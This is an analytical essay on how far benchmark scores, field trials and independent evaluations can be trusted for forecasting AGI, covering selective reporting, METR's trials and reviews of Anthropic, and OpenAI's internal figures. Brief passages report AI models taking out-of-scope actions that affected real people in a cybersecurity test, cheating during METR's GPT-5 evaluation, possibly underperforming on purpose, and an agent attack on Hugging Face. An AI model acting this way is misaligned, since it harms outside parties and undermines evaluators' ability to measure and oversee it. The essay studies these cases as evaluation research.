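When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent, and α determines how quickly its score rises with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This put models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

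They then divided recent benchmarks into nine that at least one of eight large developers had reported and ten that none had. If developers trained models for the benchmarks they reported, or reported only those on which their models did well, the models should look more capable on the first group. The models did, but only by 0.12 units.

A difference of 0.12 units is about 0.22 years of progress at 0.55 units a year, or just over two and a half months. Ho and colleagues estimate it at a sixth of a year, which fits the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that they measured from April 2024 onwards. By their conversion to METR's measure, the same difference corresponds to a time horizon about 1.6 times as long.

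To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. These splits often produced a difference as large as the real one. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. They concluded that the data gave no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

That result does not show that gaming is rare, because a test with only 19 benchmarks could miss quite a large effect. If the random differences followed a roughly normal distribution, the real difference would have had to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach the usual threshold for significance. The result is compatible both with no inflation and with twice as much as Ho and colleagues found.

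The definition of a reported benchmark may also have diluted the effect. A benchmark counted as reported for every model once any developer had published a score on it. If only xAI had tuned its models for a benchmark, other developers' results would have made the advantage look smaller. Ho and colleagues also left out models that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark. This makes sense for measuring general progress, but it removes some of the cases where gaming would have been easiest to find.

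The test cannot detect flattering settings if they raise scores on both groups of benchmarks. If generous computing budgets added 0.3 units to a model's apparent capability on reported and unreported benchmarks alike, the difference between the groups would still be zero. When several settings were available for the same model, Ho and colleagues kept the highest score, so some of this inflation may be in their data. But Epoch AI ran five of the 38 benchmarks itself with consistent settings, so developers' choices could not have affected those scores.

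Google DeepMind paid for the study, which examined its behaviour and that of other developers. But Ho and colleagues published their data and code, and the test's main weaknesses come from its design and the small number of benchmarks, both of which anyone can check.

### Effects on level and speed

Inflation that grows over time causes a larger forecasting error than constant inflation, as with the staff surveys at Anthropic. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone when capability is 1.65 units above the best current model's measured level. At 0.55 units a year, that is three years away. If measured levels have always been 0.12 units too high, the milestone will arrive about two and a half months late. If the inflation instead grew from zero to 0.12 units over the last two years, and the forecaster measured the rate of progress over the same period, the true rate was only 0.49 units a year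 and the milestone will arrive about seven months late.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the measured rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks each time, most estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. At those rates, the same milestone would be 2.6 to 3.8 years away. Someone who wanted progress to look fast or slow could shift the date by several months through the choice of benchmarks, without changing any individual score.

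Growing inflation on reported benchmarks probably does not explain much of the recent acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. To account for the change alone, gaming would have had to add about 0.34 units every year, or 0.45 units by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. That is nearly four times the difference they found between reported and unreported benchmarks. More generous settings could have contributed more, because their test would have missed them. However, METR ran its own tests and also found signs that progress sped up in 2024.

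For Chatbot Arena, the evidence on speed is weaker. Nobody outside LMArena knows how many versions developers tested privately before January 2025. If Meta went from privately testing one version to testing 27, luck alone would have made its next model look 10 to 20 points better. Going from 27 to 54 would add only another 1 to 3 points. Luck in private testing therefore cannot keep producing large false gains, but gains from tuning for the leaderboard have no such clear limit.

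### A test that would settle the size

An outside tester could measure the three choices separately by starting with a developer's published scores and removing one advantage at a time.

| What the tester measures | What a drop from the row above would show |
|---|---|
| The developer's published scores | – |
| The same version, settings and benchmarks, run again | Luck |
| The released version, with the developer's settings | Choice of version |
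| The released version, with standard settings | Choice of settings |
| The released version, with standard settings, on a full list of benchmarks | Choice of benchmarks |

The tester would have to fix the standard settings and the list of benchmarks before seeing any results. For the last row, it would also need a common scale such as the one Ho and colleagues built, because raw percentages on different benchmarks are not comparable. Every row would need new questions, so that leaked answers could not raise all the scores together. Repeating the procedure for several years of releases would show whether the inflation was growing.

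LMArena could measure the effect of luck from votes it already has. For every model whose developer tested several private versions, it could compare the chosen version's score when the developer chose it with the same version's score from later votes only. With 3,000 votes before and 3,000 after, each comparison would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaging over 20 releases would reduce that to about 1.6, which is precise enough to detect an inflation of 10 points.

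## Whether benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work

Even if developers reported every score fairly, forecasters would see results only for work that someone can turn into a test. Benchmark designers need tasks that every model can attempt under the same conditions, and a quick way to tell good answers from bad ones. This favours short, precisely stated tasks that a program can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work.

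Long tasks are rare in benchmarks partly because they are expensive to prepare. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which measured time horizons for METR, required timing experts at work, and timing one person on a week-long task costs a week's pay. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, acknowledged that it had far fewer very long tasks than short ones and had more often guessed how long the very long ones would take a person. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

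Turning real work into a test can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks use software problems that people wrote for human collaborators, who often discussed them at length. The tests that came with the original solution can be so strict that they fail a model that solves the problem in a different way.

### A different error from hidden failures

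Results on testable tasks provide no direct evidence about other work, even when a developer corrects for hidden failures by publishing every attempt. A larger benchmark of the same kind doesn't provide that evidence either, because it only measures performance on testable tasks more precisely.

The choice of tasks can also distort the measured speed of progress. Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, which needs a way to reward good answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that this training method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

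Suppose AI will qualify as AGI once it can handle tasks 100 times as long as it can today, on both testable and open-ended work. If that length doubles every four months on both, this will take about 27 months. If it doubles only every eight months on open-ended work, AGI will take 53 months, and a forecaster who relied on benchmarks would expect it more than two years too early. But if open-ended work follows the same trend as testable work with a one-year lag, the forecast will be off by only a year. An AGI date therefore depends most on whether the gap between the two kinds of work is growing.

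### METR's trials with software developers

Forecasters can look for such a gap with field measurements, which record what AI does in real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The tasks came from mature open-source projects on which the developers had an average of five years' experience. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

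The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

Forecasters who rely on staff surveys may overestimate how much AI speeds up work. Developers in METR's trial reported that AI cut their working time by 20 percent, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower with it. Anthropic's employees reported the same speedup in the earlier of the two surveys that the AI Futures Project used. Their later estimate, that AI made them 4 times as fast, would be much harder to explain as pure misjudgement.

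The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. People who know a project very well have less to gain from a tool that explains it to them, and mature projects often have strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut working time by 18 percent for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so either group might have gained nothing.

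METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers even less willing to risk a slow task.

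Unlike best-of-n reporting, which leaves out AI's worst results, this selection effect leaves out its best. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. If AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three, the average saving is 27.5 percent. But if the developer holds back those three tasks, the saving measured in the trial will be only 5 percent.

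Unfinished tasks may have added to the problem. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if the trial banned AI for it, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was banned. If developers mostly gave up on the longest of these tasks, the ones they completed would be unusually quick, and AI would look less helpful than it was.

METR concludes that the true speedup for these developers was probably larger than the measured one. However, saving time does not always mean producing more value. Some developers chose different kinds of task when they could use AI, and some produced work of different quality. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster among the returning developers is encouraging, but these problems make it poor evidence of how quickly AI improved.

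METR is considering trials in which developers work on fixed tasks, so that they cannot withhold any tasks. But someone would then have to choose and specify the tasks in advance, which would make the trials more like benchmarks.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Another way to compare tests with real work is to grade the same answers by both standards. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The code often worked but was not ready to use, because it lacked adequate tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

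METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, which counts a solution as correct if it passes a project's automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 of these changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

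The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. They rejected code because it was badly written, broke something else or did not do its main job. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR used human-written changes as a baseline to correct for this. After the correction, the agents' scores were still about half their benchmark scores.

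If real scores were always half the automatic ones, the automatic scores would still give the correct relative rate of improvement. The study also found weaker evidence that the maintainers' assessments improved more slowly than the automatic scores.

METR also warns that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their code after feedback. If one round of comments fixed half of the rejected changes, maintainers would accept about three quarters of the code that passed the tests. How much a forecaster should discount benchmark scores therefore depends on whether the question is what AI can do alone or with a reviewer. AGI forecasts mostly concern work without a human reviewer, but an agent that can correct its code after another AI reviews it would still meet that condition.

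### The Remote Labor Index

Software is only a small part of what people do at work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a wider range of paid freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or an average of at least 25 hours per project. The average project was worth about $600.

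In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

When the index was launched, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. Eight months later, in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, or about 39 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. These results predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

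In July, the best model on the index still fell short of a professional on five projects out of six, but it completed more than six times as many projects successfully as the best agent had eight months earlier. A forecaster who looked only at the July success rate could easily underestimate how soon AI will be able to do most of these projects.

The automation rate can understate how useful AI is, because an agent gets no credit for doing most of a project well. But the rate also covers only some kinds of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index and two similar benchmarks use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Freelance work is also a selected sample, since clients are more likely to hire a stranger for work they can describe in a brief than to decide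 what their business should do next.

### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed, without human help, research tasks that its own researchers needed to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
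|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The results also depended heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

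OpenAI measured itself and chose what to measure and what to publish. The figures are still more informative than a list of successes, because they include failures and the types of work the agents did badly. An earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), explained in September that an AI system had judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

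This exclusion could bring back the bias towards checkable work. It is easy to tell whether a program runs, but it may take months to learn whether a research plan was good. Suppose agents succeed at 46 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes and 10 of 50 tasks with unclear ones. Excluding the unclear tasks would give a published rate of 46 percent, but the rate across all 150 tasks would be about 37 percent. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, so the exclusion could have affected those figures differently.

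Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautioned that these choices may have changed, so the increase does not by itself show that the agents improved. For example, suppose agents always complete 70 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of open-ended ones. If routine tasks rise from 22 to 60 percent of their work, their overall success rate will double from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents.

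Tasks of the same length could also have become harder, in which case the figures understate how much the agents improved. In September, OpenAI said that its researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks over time. To find out how much the agents improved, OpenAI would have to run old and new ones on the same tasks.

Even a perfect score on these tasks would not measure how well AI does the work researchers kept for themselves. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September post needed at least one human intervention. Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of sudden leaps in AI progress, argued the same month that people will delegate whatever they can specify as a task and keep the rest. If so, AI could complete nearly everything people delegate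 to it without being able to do their jobs.

Anthropic has made less of its field evidence public. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

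### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether it can automate AI research measure only easily checked work. In their own first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

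Other recent tests also found weaknesses in open-ended work. Owen (2026) gives an early answer of "no" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

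Progress on more checkable tasks was very rapid in the same update. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These results show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Measuring a trend requires comparable results from at least two dates, and Kapoor and colleagues have published only their first set. A score of zero useful evaluations is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how close the models came to producing something useful.

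Naam offers more direct evidence of a growing gap by comparing forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, benchmarks imply 80 percent success on tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data show and 41 times as long as Google's show. Naam also finds that the task length in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict.

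These ratios are uncertain. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR's time horizons, and notes that critics say this index may not be ideal and some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at an 80 percent threshold. If nobody could complete 15 percent of the tasks as researchers described them, an agent would need to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If nobody could complete 21 percent, no agent could reach 80 percent, even on very short tasks.

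A comparison at about 50 percent success is less sensitive to this problem. In real work, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's usual measure, the length of test tasks at which AI succeeds half the time, is now about 40 hours. If OpenAI's tasks typically take three hours, the tested length is about 13 times the length in real work. At the current pace, the tested length grows by that factor in just over 13 months, so real work would be about 13 months behind the tests if it followed the same trend.

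OpenAI's figures are not enough to tell whether the lag is stable. Between March and October, the length of task that agents completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled, assuming the mix of tasks stayed the same. METR's trend implies that tested task length roughly quadrupled in those seven months. The length of real work tasks that agents can complete may have grown as quickly or much more slowly.

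People who favour a small discount reply that field results are rising too, and that these results often describe models that are already out of date. The Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's figures both support the first claim. So does *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 job tasks. The study found that AI was improving steadily across a broad range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on a few. However, the tasks were all text-based and suitable for a language model, so they too leave out some of the work that is hardest to automate.

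Publication delays also matter. METR's code review appeared in March 2026 but covered agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, so it probably understates what today's agents can do.

But delay cannot explain all of the gap. OpenAI's October figures were only a month old when it published them, and METR's latest update tested recent models on both kinds of task, where they did much better on the checkable ones.

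### Field results that would change the discount

Forecasters could reduce their discount if real work followed the benchmark trend with a stable lag. OpenAI could test this by keeping a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including those they did themselves, and running each new agent on all of them. It would need to restore each task's original code and data, and outside experts would have to grade the results without knowing which agent produced them. If the length of the tasks agents could complete doubled about every 3.6 months, the lag would be stable, and a forecaster could add it to the date. If the length doubled only every seven months, the gap would triple in a year, and dates based on benchmarks would need a much larger correction.

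Human researchers should also attempt some of the same tasks, because otherwise readers cannot tell how many of the agents' failures were due to unclear or impossible requests. If the researchers completed only 70 percent of the tasks as first described, an agent that scored 46 percent would be about two thirds as successful as a person.

The Remote Labor Index allows a more immediate check. In the eight months to July, the odds that the best agent would match a professional on a given project rose about 7.5-fold. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the best score would be about 40 percent by December 2026. A score near 40 percent would be good evidence that performance on freelance work is following the rapid progress on benchmarks. A score below 20 percent, from the newest models with ample computing power, would be a reason to discount benchmark gains more heavily.

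METR could learn more from its trials if developers listed every task they planned to do, including those they wanted to keep out of the experiment. It could then estimate how much time AI saved on the withheld tasks, or pay developers enough to include a random sample of them. A larger speedup on the withheld tasks than on the included ones would mean the published trials had understated what AI can do in ordinary programming. Revenue cannot answer this question, because it does not measure how much of customers' work AI does.

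For open-ended work, testers could repeat METR's evaluation-design task with each new generation of models and have graders judge AI and human designs without knowing which were which. If AI designs became useful about as often as those of METR's own staff, much of the case for a growing gap would disappear. If none were useful even after models could do months of checkable work, forecasters should stop treating longer time horizons as strong evidence that AGI is near.

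## What independent evaluation corrects and what it leaves

An independent evaluation is a test that someone other than the developer runs and reports. Independence alone does not remove selection, because an outsider who tries twenty tasks and publishes only the three most striking results has filtered the evidence just as a developer might. The design of the evaluation determines how much selection it corrects.

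| Design feature | Problem it removes |
|---|---|
| Tasks fixed in advance | Choosing problems after seeing which ones the AI solves |
| Every result reported | Hidden failures |
| Disclosed budgets | Flattering settings, and costs that leave out failed attempts |
| Private test items | High scores from answers that leaked into training data |
| Blind grading | Graders who favour, or dislike, work they know is by AI |
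| Repeated runs with error bars | Lucky scores |
| Pre-registration | Changing the definition of success after seeing the results |

Pre-registration means publishing, before the test, what the testers will measure, how they will analyse it and what result would count against their claim. A fixed list of tasks cannot replace it, because testers also need to settle in advance what counts as a success. Counting special cases as successes raises OpenAI's success rate on its October problems by two fifths.

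Repeated runs also show how reliable a model is. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed on eight. In the paper's own daily tests in late August, the three best models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) frequently swapped places, so a ranking from a single day would have depended partly on luck.

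### Who tests frontier models

Sarma and colleagues name METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND among the organisations that do parts of this work, along with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These groups differ in how much they can see and who funds them.

Academic groups can test public models without a developer's help. GardenBench, for example, has about 100 everyday tasks and costs less than $50 to run, and two Canadian research councils funded it. Its independence from developers is hard to question, but it provides no information about unreleased models. Epoch AI had early access to Astra for FrontierMath Erdős, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each paid for some of Epoch's work.

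AISI has had access that ordinary customers lack. It tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Because the total number of runs is public, readers can estimate that the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11 and 35 percent, whereas a single alarming transcript would have shown only that such behaviour was possible.

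METR, a nonprofit, now has the closest access to Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. Anthropic also provides the team's hardware and workspace, which is in some tension with its own rule that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

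Government involvement does not guarantee public evidence. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Forecasters who hear that a model has passed a test under an unpublished framework cannot tell how difficult the test was.

### How much developers disclose

Most published test results still come from developers, so forecasters need to know how the developers obtained them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, drawing on similar standards in medicine and the social sciences. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the number of runs, the elicitation methods and how well human experts did. If a detail is too dangerous to publish,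 the developer should show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025. For each criterion that applied, they recorded whether a report met it at least in part.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
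| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports met the criterion in full or in part. That figure is itself a best-of-n result, because it takes the best treatment of each criterion from any test in any report. None of the reports stated what result would have disproved its conclusions. Reed and colleagues also chose three of the most detailed reports available, and some other companies published too little to grade, so typical reporting was probably worse.

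Missing details can make a model look weaker as well as stronger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. (On one test, the experts had answered a harder version.)

A developer could satisfy every item on STREAM's summary checklist and still mislead forecasters, because no item requires the developer to list the tests it ran but left out. The standard makes each reported result easier to judge but does not show how the developer selected it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, introduced in 2023, rates developers' openness more broadly. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues explain that it also covers matters such as labour practices, so a good overall rating does not necessarily mean that a developer has disclosed its failed tests.

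Tao's list of facts that announcements omit can serve as a short checklist for AI mathematics. OpenAI's October release reported the number of attempts well, but it reported computing and human help less well.

Full disclosure is of limited use if the test is faulty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including commonly used ones from five recent model releases. It found major faults, such as wrong answers or impossible instructions, in 25.7 percent of the tasks. Removing faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.

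The audit's total is a rough estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently, and some of the other faults it reported were probably false alarms. Still, it found major faults in far more of the professional tasks (38.4 percent) than the mathematics tasks (13.2 percent). If all of those tasks were unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 87 percent in mathematics and 62 percent on professional work. Some of the apparent gap between AI's mathematical and professional abilities could therefore come from faulty tasks.

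### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from its models. These reviews matter to AGI forecasters because the risks depend partly on what the models can do.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its tests had become too easy for the model. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence and found that one of the 16 answers was missing and Anthropic had counted it as a "no".

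METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated R&D in any key field. It published its original review alongside a second one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see the flaws in the evidence as Anthropic had first presented it.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that in July there had been a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report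 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is unusually direct evidence of a selection effect, because the same people could compare what Anthropic knew with what it published. Even a careful outside reader could only have guessed how much to discount the public examples.

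METR then conducted a deeper assessment with much more non-public data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This assessment pointed towards greater capability than Anthropic had acknowledged. Whether an outside evaluation corrects a developer's account of capability upwards or downwards depends on what the developer was trying to show. A company benefits if its model looks powerful when it is selling the model, but may benefit if the model looks less powerful when it is arguing that the model is safe.

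### What Anthropic could keep out

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. The publication of such a critical review is evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. But a veto can still filter the evidence, because the public would not see a review that a developer blocked.

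For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Forecasters therefore know that some evidence is missing, but Anthropic redacted so much of the important evidence that they still have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Seeing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

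In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Readers could then form their own views and judge the evaluators' work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. For example, when METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

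### Filters that remain

Evaluators also decide which tasks and models to test, and money limits their choice. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models is rising 3-fold to 18-fold each year. One academic project spent $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. Even at the low end of that range, an evaluator with a fixed budget can afford only a third as many tests a year later. It must drop models or tasks, or give each model less computing power, which could make AI look weaker than it is.

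Outside results often arrive late. METR's November review of the July models appeared nearly four months after the date it covered. The length of task that leading models can complete currently doubles in about that time. Closer access can shorten the delay. On 5 November, for example, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October.

Testing companies at regular intervals, rather than each model when it goes on sale, also helps. METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Besides benchmarks, METR used eight open-ended challenges, public information about how AI performs in real work, and "noteworthy absences of evidence", according to its progress report (METR 2026). An argument from silence like this last one is stronger when evaluators have seen enough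 of a company to know what evidence to expect.

These evaluations depend on the developers' consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

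METR's reviews since then suggest that these ties do not prevent it from criticising Anthropic, but they do not resolve the objection about authority. If a company could end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding, forecasters would mostly hear from evaluators whose findings the company tolerated. Social ties could also bias an evaluator towards overestimating AI if its staff and their friends in the companies both expect rapid progress.

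Weak elicitation is harder for outside evaluators to rule out, because they may not know how to get the best performance from a new model or whether it is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but those answers came from the company whose model it was testing.

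A negative result is weaker evidence when elicitation is poor. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some advanced ability, and a tester wrongly reports the ability in 5 percent of the models that lack it. If the tester detects it in 90 percent of the models that have it, a negative result should lower the forecaster's probability to about 3 percent. If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 50 percent, the same result should lower it only to about 12 percent.

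### When agreement is informative

Evaluators also have biases, but often different ones from developers. A company promoting a model tends to use generous settings and report its best scores, while an outsider may have a smaller budget and less practice with the model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Google reported 71.8 percent for an early Gemini model in 2023, while outside researchers reported 65.2 percent. If the two sides err in opposite directions, the truth probably lies between their results, and close agreement means neither error was large.

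Agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being strong. The developer reports success for 95 percent of strong systems and 60 percent of weak ones, while an outside test is positive for 70 percent of strong systems and 5 percent of weak ones. If the errors in the report and the test are independent, a reported success and a positive test raise the probability that the system is strong to 85 percent. If the developer reports success but the test is negative, the probability falls to 11 percent.

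Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the answers have leaked into the model's training data, in which case any system passes both tests. Two positive reports then raise the probability to only 45 percent. The possibility of a shared error removes most of the outside test's value. Restoring that value would take new, private questions, not just another test with the old ones.

Sarma and colleagues similarly call for sustained testing outside the frontier laboratories. They want governments and philanthropists to pay for evaluations that last, with fresh questions every month, tests that a program generates as it runs, and private questions under strict access controls. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI is about to transform the economy.

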